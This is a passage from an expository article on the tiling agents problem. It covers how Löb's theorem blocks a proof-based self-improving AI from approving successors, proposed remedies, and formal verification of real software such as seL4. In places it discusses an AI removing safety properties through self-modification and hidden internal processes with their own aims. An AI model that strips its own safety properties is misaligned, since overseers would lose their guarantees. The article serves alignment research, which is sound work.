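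For the bad setting of 3 and 5, the parent can easily prove that 3 × 5 is 15. But to rule out the offspring choosing 3 and 5, it must also prove that T contains no proof of "3 × 5 = 12". T would be inconsistent if it contained one, so the parent has to prove, within T, that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

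The parent could avoid the difficulty by running a copy of the offspring and watching it choose 2 and 6. This works for such a small puzzle, but it requires the parent to predict the offspring's action, which the parent can't do when the offspring is much smarter.

### Löb's theorem

Consistency is enough for the register puzzle because anyone can check the sums. Other goals involve statements that no calculation can settle, so the parent has to know more about T than that it is consistent. Löb's theorem covers statements of every kind that T can express:

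If T proves "if C has a proof in T, then C is true", then T already proves C.

The proof uses the symbol □C to mean "C has a proof in T". It relies on three facts about T:

- If T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement has a proof. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T can reproduce any calculation.
- T proves that proofs can be combined. If "A implies B" has a proof and A has a proof, then B has a proof.
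- T proves the first fact about itself. If A has a proof, then "A has a proof" has one too.

The argument also needs a statement that refers to itself. Arithmetic can express such statements by giving every sentence a code number, much as the program q in the previous section could use its own text. Let L be the statement "if L has a proof in T, then C is true". T then proves each of these lines in turn:

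1. L ↔ (□L → C). L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then C is true". This holds because of how L is built.
2. □(L → (□L → C)). The left-to-right half of line 1 has a proof, so by the first fact T proves that it has one.
3. □L → □(□L → C). If L has a proof, combining it with the proof in line 2 gives a proof of "if L has a proof, then C is true".
4. □L → (□□L → □C). If L has a proof, and "L has a proof" also has a proof, then C has a proof. This combines proofs once more.
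5. □L → □□L. If L has a proof, then "L has a proof" has one too. This is the third fact.
6. □L → □C. If L has a proof, then C has a proof. This follows from lines 4 and 5.
7. □C → C. If C has a proof, then C is true. This is the assumption of the theorem.
8. □L → C. If L has a proof, then C is true. This follows from lines 6 and 7.
9. L. Line 8 is what line 1 requires for L to be true, so T has now proved L.
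10. □L. L has a proof, namely the one that has just ended, so T proves this by the first fact.
11. C. Line 8 says that C is true if L has a proof, and line 10 says that L has one.

The first six lines hold for any C, true or false. Only line 7 assumes that if T proves C, then C is true, and the remaining lines use that assumption to prove C. Gödel's result is the special case where C is "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that "0 = 1" has no proof in T. T would then prove line 7 for "0 = 1", and therefore "0 = 1".

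The parent can't simply assume what it cannot prove. Suppose its designers added to T the axiom that any setting achieves the goal if T, including this new axiom, proves that it does. Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system, which would therefore prove that every setting achieves the goal, including 3 and 5. The parent would not gain a trustworthy offspring, and it could no longer rely on its own arithmetic.

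T can prove line 7 for the setting of 2 and 6 because it can prove directly that this setting works. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on reasoning by informal mathematical arguments, describes Löb's theorem as the result that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer. The parent can therefore trust the offspring only on problems the parent has already solved, for which it doesn't need an offspring.

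### Ever weaker successors

A stronger system can prove that T is sound, even though T can't. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can conclude that whatever an offspring using T proves is true, and so can approve that offspring. It can't approve an offspring that uses T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well. Approving that offspring would require a parent with a still stronger system, T₂, whose extra axioms state that whatever T₁ proves is true.

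Logicians usually build such stacks upwards. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who repeatedly extended a system with the statement that it is consistent, and to Solomon Feferman, who added stronger statements that what the system proves is true. A person who trusts a system can move up the stack by accepting new axioms, but a line of agents that demand proof can only move down. If the first agent uses T₃, its successor can use T₂, the next T₁ and the next T. After that, each system must be weaker than T, until too little arithmetic remains to check a successor.

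Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't help. A parent whose system includes T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on must still give its offspring one system from the list, such as T₁₀₀₀, and the countdown starts from there.

Designers could make the countdown very long, however. With a billion levels and one rewrite a second, it would last about 32 years, and a number as large as 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits to write. The more serious problem is that the design doesn't tile, meaning that no agent can approve a successor with the same proof system as its own. Nor can an agent approve a successor with a stronger system, which a seed AI might well want to build.

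Whether the line of successors must end depends on how much each parent has to prove about the next system. Suppose the agents care only about rules such as "this program never transfers money without a signature". If the program broke the rule, a finite calculation would reveal the unsigned transfer, so a system that had proved the rule would contradict itself. The parent therefore only has to prove that the offspring's system is consistent. Walsh reports that there are infinite computable sequences of consistent systems in which each proves the next one consistent. The known examples are artificial, and Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers, can't prove, for any such sequence, that every system in it proves the next one consistent. One proposed remedy for the Löbian obstacle uses a sequence of this kind.

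More ambitious goals, such as establishing that a program makes no more errors after some point, rule out even artificial sequences. To trust an offspring about such claims, the parent needs a proof that the offspring's system never gets one wrong. Walsh describes a proof that no computer program can list an endless sequence of reliable systems in which each proves this about the next. A line of agents in which each writes the next, without outside help, would amount to such a program. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that for a still stronger kind of reliability, no endless sequence exists, computable or not.

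### What a weaker system can no longer prove

Peano arithmetic consists of basic axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, plus the rule of induction. If a statement holds for 0, and holds for each number whenever it holds for the one before, induction shows that it holds for every number. Peano arithmetic can prove most everyday facts about whole numbers, but not a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

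Goodstein's theorem is about sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1 again, and so on. The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. For the one that starts from 4, the number of steps has more than 120 million digits.

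Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0 from any particular starting number, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove this for all starting numbers at once. The next system up the stack can, because it proves that Peano arithmetic contains a proof for each starting number, and it has the axiom that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

Suppose a parent uses the stronger system and its offspring uses Peano arithmetic. A proposed rewrite contains a loop that generates the Goodstein sequence for any number it receives, and the specification requires the loop to stop. The parent could approve the rewrite, but the offspring would have to reject it. The gate stays sound but becomes less complete with each generation. The practical loss may be small, since hardly any useful software contains such a loop, but each generation certainly loses one level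 of the trust it needs to approve further successors.

### Weaver's rational reasoner

The mathematician Nik Weaver raised a related puzzle about people in *Predicativity beyond Γ₀* (2007). Suppose a rational person holds some view of which mathematical reasoning is legitimate, and outsiders can show that this person would accept every statement in a certain set. The person should be able to see this too, and then accept something further, such as the statement that the set contains no contradictions. In that case, the set was not a complete list of what the person would accept.

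Weaver objected to a widely accepted claim about the limits of predicativism, the view that mathematicians must build sets up from below. The claim is that a predicativist can accept each of a series of results but can't accept the whole series at once. Weaver found this hard to believe, because the step from each result to the next is essentially the same and the predicativist understands induction. There might be a reason for such a limit if, for example, the person rejects infinite sets and so doesn't recognise the set of statements as legitimate. But Weaver thought that anyone who defended such a limit had to explain what stops the person from accepting the whole series.

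Löb's theorem stops a formal system from concluding, in general, that a statement is true because it has a proof in that system. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) applies this problem to machines, in response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In its example, a machine may perform some action only after it has proved a certain statement. It builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine still can't act, because the report shows only that the statement has a proof, not that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already prove that the check will succeed.

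The machine might have a short proof that a proof exists, but the proof itself might be too long for any computer to write out. In that case, the machine can't rely on its own reasoning, let alone the assistant's.

In both cases, the designers could let the machine act on "this statement has a proof" as well as on the statement itself. But this change doesn't help with some general statements, such as the claim that no number encodes a proof of "0 = 1". The machine can prove that any particular number doesn't encode such a proof by decoding it and checking. It can also prove that each of these individual statements has a proof. If a number did encode a proof of "0 = 1", the system would be contradictory and would prove everything, including that the number doesn't encode one. Yet the machine can't prove the general claim, since that would establish the system's consistency.

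Weaver thought it even harder for a machine to let a second agent act on its own judgement. The machine has to believe only one of the assistant's statements at a time, but it must approve all of a successor's judgements in advance.

### How far the obstacle reaches

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that Löb's theorem would prevent anyone from building a self-improving AI. The theorem also applies to people when they reason within a formal system, yet they still build better tools and train students who surpass them. People also rarely claim that everything they believe is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts that the logician Raymond Smullyan called reasoners "modest" if they are confident in particular beliefs they have proofs for but lack general confidence in their own beliefs. The paper proposes a logic for agents in which Löb's theorem can't be derived.

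The theorem also gives no reason to think that T is unsound. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using one principle that arithmetic can't prove. Walsh notes that nearly everyone regards the other principles in Gentzen's proof as acceptable even by very strict standards. Someone who accepts the extra principle has good grounds, from outside the system, to trust arithmetic.

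The parent in the register example can at least prove that if T is consistent, the offspring will never choose a bad setting. A human engineer who read this proof would probably be satisfied, since mathematicians have used arithmetic for centuries without finding a contradiction. The parent rejects the offspring because the parent's rule for accepting successors requires a proof that doesn't assume T is consistent. The obstacle therefore comes as much from this rule as from any doubt about the offspring.

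How much this matters for real systems depends on how much they rely on proof. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agents in this model act only on a proof that an action achieves the goal, so probable success isn't enough, whereas most theories assume that rational agents maximise utility. MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available model of reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms.

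Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons to study the obstacle anyway. First, engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and an AI might do the same for its most dangerous rewrites. Second, they reported that many of the same difficulties also arise in early systems that assign probabilities to logical statements, so replacing certainty with probability isn't enough by itself.

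Other kinds of uncertain reasoning may avoid this problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a hypothetical "heuristic estimator", which would estimate a mathematical quantity from the arguments it has been given and revise the estimate when given new ones. Such an estimator could revise its estimate because of an argument that a further argument exists, without having to find the further argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, because later arguments can overturn any conclusion the estimator reaches. A gate built on such estimates would lack the certainty that made proof attractive for a long series of rewrites.

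## Ways to trust a successor despite Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem stops a parent from proving that everything its own proof system proves is true. Researchers have looked for ways to approve a successor without such a proof, by asking for a weaker guarantee, changing the logic or replacing proof with probability, but each approach involves a trade-off.

### Four demands on an agent that trusts itself

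In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named several things that an agent ought to be able to do but that an agent relying on formal proof cannot:

- Approve a successor with a proof system as strong as its own, generation after generation, so that trust never runs out.
- Believe a general statement if it knows that it can prove every particular case.
- Act on the knowledge that it could prove something, without writing out the proof.
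- Trust another machine's proofs as much as its own, if both machines reason by the same rules.

A seed AI most needs trust that never runs out, because it expects to go through many generations. Weaver's example about proofs of "0 = 1" shows that no remedy can meet the demand about general statements exactly as stated, but designers can still let the agent act as if it had drawn the general conclusion.

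### A countdown that never reaches zero

If each successor uses a slightly weaker proof system than its parent, an ordinary sequence of these systems eventually ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a sequence that never ends, but it relies on a false axiom.

The axiom concerns set theory, the system on which mathematicians base nearly all their work. Set theory is almost certainly consistent, but ordinary arithmetic can't prove it. Suppose every agent in the line nevertheless assumes that set theory is inconsistent. Under that assumption, some number encodes a proof of "0 = 1" in set theory, and K is the smallest such number. The first agent has K levels of trust, its successor has K − 1, the next K − 2, and so on. Each agent has one more level than its successor, so it can approve the successor just as an agent using T₃ can approve one using T₂.

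The countdown never reaches zero because K doesn't exist. The thousandth agent can check by calculation that no number up to 1,000 encodes a contradiction in set theory, so it concludes that K is greater than 1,000 and that it still has at least one level left. The millionth agent can do the same with the numbers up to 1,000,000.

Despite the false axiom, the agents' systems are consistent if set theory is, so they never prove a false statement that a finite calculation could refute. For example, if they prove that a program never transfers money without a signature, it never does. But they can be wrong about whether something will eventually happen. An agent searching for a contradiction in set theory would be certain of finding one, even though the search would never end.

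The series secures lasting trust and keeps every system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. It doesn't help an agent trust an assistant with the same number of levels, because Löb's theorem still applies when the two are equal. Weaver called the 2013 constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor", which was probably unavoidable without changing the problem.

### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

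Benya Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a remedy called parametric polymorphism that needs no false axiom. All the agents use the same proof system, T, which contains a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for an unspecified whole number. T has one special axiom:

If κ is greater than 0, and T proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

An agent acts only after proving that the action will keep things safe for the next κ steps. Suppose a parent agent considers building an offspring that follows the same rule. The offspring will have proved that any action it takes is safe for κ steps, and the special axiom lets the parent conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the offspring takes one step, which the parent can check directly, so the whole plan is safe for κ steps. The parent can therefore approve the offspring, which can approve its own offspring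 in the same way.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this reasoning because the axiom guarantees only a slightly weaker version of each provable statement, with κ − 1 in place of κ. People can also convince themselves that the axiom is harmless. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect, so everything T proves is true of 0. When κ is 1, the axiom means that whatever T proves is true of 0, which is correct. The same argument works for 2, 3 and every later number. Anyone who accepts this argument can conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps, and therefore for ever.

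The agents can't reach that last conclusion themselves, and their goal has to be one they can maintain step by step. They also don't fully trust other machines. If an assistant reports a proof that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent can infer only that the action is safe for κ − 1, one step fewer than its rule requires.

### Programs that accept chocolate

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a simpler example of trust based on counting steps. Someone asks a program X either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, accepts only successors that say yes to chocolate, accepts only successors that accept only such successors, and so on. To answer, X may consult an oracle that reports which statements are provable in ordinary arithmetic.

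A program that refuses every successor is a winner, but it never improves. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself is also a winner, but it refuses any successor whose code differs even trivially from its own. A program that accepts every program that arithmetic proves to be a winner has to reject itself, because arithmetic can't prove its own soundness.

Suppose X instead accepts Y whenever arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, but it also accepts programs that refuse chocolate. Let Y be one of these. If X accepts Y, then X is a loser, so "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" is true because its condition is false. A proof that X accepts Y would therefore yield a proof of that statement, which would make X accept Y. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that X accepts Y, and X therefore accepts Y.

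Under the rule that works, X accepts a successor Y only if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X always accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Any successor it accepts therefore can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. The same argument rules out losing in any number of steps, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. X accepts itself, modified versions of itself and every program that arithmetic proves to be a winner.

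In a variant from the discussion below the post, X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts no successor X would reject. This is also safe, but it would suit a seed AI badly. Successors could become stricter, but even one with better judgement could not approve a design that its predecessor would have rejected.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, solved the same puzzle by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Here, a program is good if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. Payor's program accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor is good. It can then easily prove itself good, because the definition requires only what the program's rule already guarantees.

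However, getting from "every successor will have a proof" to "every successor will take the chocolate" still requires trusting the proofs. Payor's program also rejects a successor that accepts a proof that a proof exists, so it doesn't meet the requirement that an agent act on what it could prove. Payor called the method brittle and noted that someone else had suggested it 13 years earlier.

### A version that runs on a computer

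Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, wrote software that carries out reasoning much like parametric polymorphism. They used HOL4, one of a family of proof assistants that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as popular. Proof assistants help people write proofs and check every step. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can refer to sets and functions as well as individual numbers.

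One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The simplest safeguard is an update mechanism that updates can't modify. It accepts a new version only if there is a proof that the version is safe until the next update, and only if the version either keeps the update mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or removes it. The designers then have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true.

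A gate that allows updates to the update mechanism has to trust proofs about what later gates will accept. Fallenstein and Kumar write "Safe t v" for the statement that version v, and any later versions it permits, will behave safely for t updates. They justify the extra trust with assumptions about strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones, and standard set theory can't prove that any exist.

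The gate installs version v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

For every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another, then Safe t v.

The software proves that whenever such a proof exists, the following is true:

For every t, if there are t + 1 inaccessible cardinals, one inside another, then Safe t v.

Trusting the proof therefore requires one extra cardinal. But an initial version that must be safe for t + 1 updates needs its replacement to be safe for only t, because installing the replacement uses one update. This offsets the extra cardinal, as happens with κ, so later versions can use the same argument.

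To cover any number of updates, the designers must assume that there are enough inaccessible cardinals for every t. A single Mahlo cardinal, which is much larger, would be more than enough. Fallenstein and Kumar note that set theorists quite often assume that one exists. This assumption is unproved but not known to be false, so it is preferable to an axiom that set theory is inconsistent.

The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code and about 1,000 lines of proof script. It proves the theorems about trust, but the self-replacing system itself was left for future work. The theorem prover Milawa already lets users replace its entire proof checker if they can prove that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. This avoids Löb's theorem because nobody has to prove that the old checker is sound. The new checker may accept shorter proofs, but it can't prove any new theorems.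 Fallenstein and Kumar suggested asking instead for a proof that the new checker is sound, which would also allow stronger checkers.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that fully trusts its successors may leave important work to them for ever. Suppose there is one agent for each day, without end, and each of them wants itself or a later agent to press a button. It doesn't matter which day this happens. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Today's agent can reason as follows:

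1. Tomorrow's agent follows the same rule. If it doesn't press the button, it will have proved that a later agent will.
2. Whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true.
3. So either tomorrow's agent or a later one will press the button.
4. Today's agent therefore doesn't need to.

Every other agent can reason in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. According to the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the flaw is building a series of logical systems in which each one implies that the next one is sound. Each agent is confident that the button will be pressed only because the next agent is, whether or not anyone ever presses it. A deadline would solve the problem, because the last agent would have nobody to leave the job to.

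With the endless countdown, agents can put off pressing the button forever. They believe that their line of trust stops at K, so some agent must press the button before then, but K never arrives. Parametric polymorphism avoids this problem. An agent whose goal is to press the button within κ steps has to allow for κ being 0, so it must press the button now. But it would do so even if waiting were better, so it can't leave open-ended tasks to its successors.

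The paradox is less of a problem for prohibitions. If a line of agents must never overwrite a file, any violation happens on a particular day and a particular agent commits it. But a friendly AI would presumably also have to achieve goals, some of which may have no natural deadline.

The post also reproduces the paradox without formal proofs. Its agents consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. An agent doesn't press the button if the oracle tells it that someone will press it later. The oracle can give every agent this answer without contradicting itself, because each answer depends only on the next. Giving up proof is therefore not enough to make trust well founded.

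### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver addressed the demands that concern an agent's own proofs and those of other machines. His system distinguishes true statements from assertible ones, which have a perfect rational justification. The agent can always infer "A is assertible" from "A", but has no general rule for inferring "A" from "A is assertible". Instead, Weaver changes the conditions under which the agent may act, so that "A is assertible" permits any action that A would permit.

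The system has an axiom stating that its main axioms are assertible. It can show that a proof's conclusion is also assertible by going through the proof line by line, and it can prove that this holds for all its proofs. If an assistant reports a proof of A, the agent concludes that A is assertible and acts. It does the same if it knows that a proof exists but can't write it out. If it knows that every case of a general statement has a proof, it concludes that every case is assertible, and then that the general statement is too.

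The rule also covers a case in which simpler fixes fail. Suppose the agent proves "either A is true or A has a proof" without proving either half. If its proofs are reliable, A is true in both cases, so the agent ought to act. But a rule that lets it act only once it has proved "A" or proved "A has a proof" doesn't apply. In Weaver's system, A is assertible in both cases, so the agent can act.

A system that can express statements about its own assertions risks contradictions from sentences such as "this sentence is not assertible". Weaver's system avoids them by assuming neither that whatever is assertible is true nor that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. He proved that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible.

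This guarantee can fail even when an agent's axioms are consistent. Weaver gives the example of ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This combination is consistent, but the system built on it proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, so an agent following Weaver's rule would treat "0 = 1" as grounds for action. Agents with a false axiom about set theory therefore couldn't count on his guarantee.

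These rules let an agent trust an assistant's proofs, but not yet a successor's decisions. Weaver's simpler suggestion is to let a successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

His other suggestion lets the successor act. The first agent has to prove that success is assertible κ₁ times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". For its successor the number is κ₂, for the next κ₃, and so on, each number being one less than the one before. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep falling forever without going below zero, but the axioms never specify κ₁, and any finite set of them is consistent, so the whole set is too. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. The agents can keep trusting their successors indefinitely, but they prove only that success is assertible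 many times over, not that it will happen.

### Logics in which Löb's theorem fails

Changing the rules for belief is another way round the obstacle. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach shows that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can consider sentences about their own beliefs. A common logic of belief, for example, assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction, and that if it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Adding sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3" makes Löb's theorem follow, and the logic then proves that the agent does believe a contradiction.

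Ahrenbach drops the rule that agents who believe something also believe that they believe it. He replaces it with a modest rule that agents believe something only if they think they might know it. An alternative logic requires only that the agents' evidence not rule out that they know it. The agents can't always tell whether they know something, but Löb's theorem no longer follows, and their beliefs can remain consistent.

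This remedy doesn't work for a gate that relies on formal proofs. The rule that Ahrenbach drops corresponds to one of the facts behind Löb's theorem: if a statement has a proof, arithmetic can prove that it has one. A designer can't remove this fact from a system that contains ordinary arithmetic. The logics could still describe an AI whose beliefs come from evidence, but Ahrenbach doesn't use them to show that such an AI would approve a successor.

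### From proof to probability

An agent could also stop demanding proof and choose whatever has the best expected result. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). This removes an obstacle, but Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

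Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, most agents would refuse, because paying would now only lose them $10. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

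Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes the reason for the rewrite. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, specifying what to do after each possible observation, rather than choosing each action separately as in the earlier UDT 1.0.

The theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it is built. The world mustn't punish it for being written in one programming language instead of another, for example. For any policy π that includes self-modification, another policy, eff(π), produces the same outward behaviour without it. If π has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it pretend to use the iron and then act as the rewired robot would. Fairness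 makes the two equally good:

expected utility of π = expected utility of eff(π)

So the agent never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles all the agent's choices in advance. No version of the agent has to trust another whose choices it can't foresee, so the result doesn't meet the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red looks better whenever q is above two thirds, so an agent that expects itself to press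 red can end up with $5 instead of $10, and it would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

The theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore assumes, in addition to fairness, that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the action the agent would take. If the agent strictly prefers some self-modification, fairness implies that its policy is no better than one that gets the same results without self-modification. The added assumption then implies that the ordinary action in that policy looks at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the preference.

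Demski and colleagues objected that the proof relies too heavily on the added assumption. The agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and the proof explains little about why the agent's way of deciding deserves trust.

They then proved a third theorem, which replaces that assumption with narrower ones. Each self-modification may change only one other choice and can't force further modifications. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not which action it will pick. This barely satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

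The theorems show only that an agent has no reason to change how it decides. It could still make a change it considers equally good, and none of the theorems shows that it would approve an improvement. The fairness assumption also rules out a main reason for a seed AI to rewrite itself. Faster code is useful because it lets a system with limited time make better choices, but these agents always find the best choice by their own standards.

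### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

A more realistic agent would be unsure of the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns probabilities in this situation. It treats probabilities like prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no reasonably simple strategy can keep making money from their errors. As Payor understands it, a logical inductor also comes to trust its future self. If it learns that its future self will give an event a probability of 70%, its own estimate approaches 70% in the long run.

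The guarantee holds only in the long run, which may be too late for a line of successors. It allows any finite number of serious mistakes along the way, and one of them could be approving a bad successor. Payor also asks why anyone should expect the probabilities to be sensible about the safety questions that matter. An agent that needs only a high probability for each generation can keep the total risk small by raising the required level each time, but this works only if the probabilities are accurate.

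Combining logical induction with updateless decision theory creates further problems. An updateless agent judges its actions by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act on what it has since worked out, unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet know how to guarantee this.

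The agent also has to consider what it would do in each state of belief it might be in, but a full description of such a state is too long for a logical inductor to assign it a probability. At any time, the inductor assigns probabilities to only a limited number of statements, all far shorter than a full description of its own beliefs. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for statements that are too long. Demski and colleagues think these and similar rules might lead to a better theorem, but this is still a conjecture.

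### Is the problem worth solving?

MIRI argued that if self-improving AIs may come to far surpass human intelligence, it is vital that the first one reason reliably about its future versions. Demski and colleagues think the same kind of theorem might also show when people can trust an AI, or when an AI would be content to let people correct it. In their view, a safety property should survive self-modification even if the designers believe they have made self-modification impossible. Otherwise, safety depends on the AI never getting the chance to remove the property.

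Sceptics doubt that the agents in these theorems are enough like real AI for the results to apply. A trained network doesn't normally choose its actions by searching for proofs, and it can't calculate the best possible policy. The theorems could still expose mistakes that any self-improving system might make, such as the endless delay in the procrastination paradox. But the argument for studying them is weaker if people are unlikely to build any AI that faces the problem in this form.

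Other researchers would avoid most of the difficulty by keeping an upper level that the system never rewrites. Everything below that level could improve, including the system's knowledge, planning and search for proofs. The designers would have to show only once that the fixed level is sound, as with an operating system that can't change its own update mechanism.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design that allows more change. It is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level determines how the level below it works. A gate between levels accepts a change only with a proof, and the system can change a gate's rules only through the gate one level up. In one example, the system proposes treating a list of numbers as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepts this because programs that already worked, such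 as (+ 1 2), still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer.

Language models can propose both the changes and the proofs, since the gate works even if their author is untrustworthy. However, the system can't change the small program that checks the proofs, so even this tower depends on a fixed part. That seems a small limitation, because a proof checker can be simple and the system can still improve almost everything else. Amin's requirement that existing programs keep working as before is more restrictive, since a seed AI may need to change some of its old behaviour.

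A fixed upper level is less reassuring in a system that learns, because its designers may keep the training program unchanged and still not know what the trained network contains. Demski argues that they would need to rule out a process inside the network with aims of its own, including aims about self-improvement. A proof about the training program wouldn't rule out such a process unless it also covered everything the program might produce.

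Much of the early research took place at MIRI, but few people kept it up. By late 2024, Demski knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on the problem, and had no funding for it. Demski thought people had stopped partly because they expected advanced AI to arrive soon, while the theory was far from giving practical advice. Demski had also lost interest in the approaches based on Löb's theorem, because probability seemed to offer strong enough results with solutions that looked less suspicious. Payor, by contrast, expects that researchers can achieve anything with logic that they can with probabilities, once they find the missing pieces.

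## Proving the program and hardware that actually run

When a successor needs a proof before it can take over, the proof is about a mathematical description of the successor, but the successor itself runs as a compiled program on a physical machine. The proof applies to that program only if every layer between the description and the machine works as the proof assumes.

### The layers beneath a proof

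Suppose a seed AI has proved that its new memory search always finds the right memories. The search could still fail because of a fault in any of these layers:

- Specification: the definition of "the right memories" leaves out some that the AI needs.
- Source code: the proof is about a method of searching, and the code that carries out the method contains a slip.
- Compiler: the program that translates source code into machine instructions gets one line wrong.
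- Proof checker: a bug lets an invalid proof through.
- Operating system: it allows another program to overwrite the search's data.
- Chip: the processor departs from its manual in some rare case.
- Physical faults: radiation flips a bit, or the power fails halfway through a write.

Researchers have verified working examples of every layer except the first and the last. Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people want, and a proof about physical faults can only put an upper bound on their probability.

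### The seL4 kernel

The best-known precedent is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel decides which programs can use which parts of memory, so a fault in it can undermine everything that runs on top. In 2009, seL4's developers used Isabelle, a proof assistant, to prove that the kernel's C code meets a formal specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof and its supporting material have about 200,000 lines (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*).

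*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, puts the effort at about 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code, for a total of roughly $3 million. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives 22 person-years, probably because it also counts general tools that later projects could reuse. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme, that seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

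The effort of maintaining such a proof matters more for a system that keeps rewriting itself. When seL4's developers added one feature to the kernel, verifying it again took about a person-year. Verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work.

More automatic tools, such as Dafny, have a different weakness. Amazon found that code it had already verified with Dafny could fail verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits. A gate built on such a tool would stay sound but reject many harmless rewrites.

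### Thompson's compiler and CakeML

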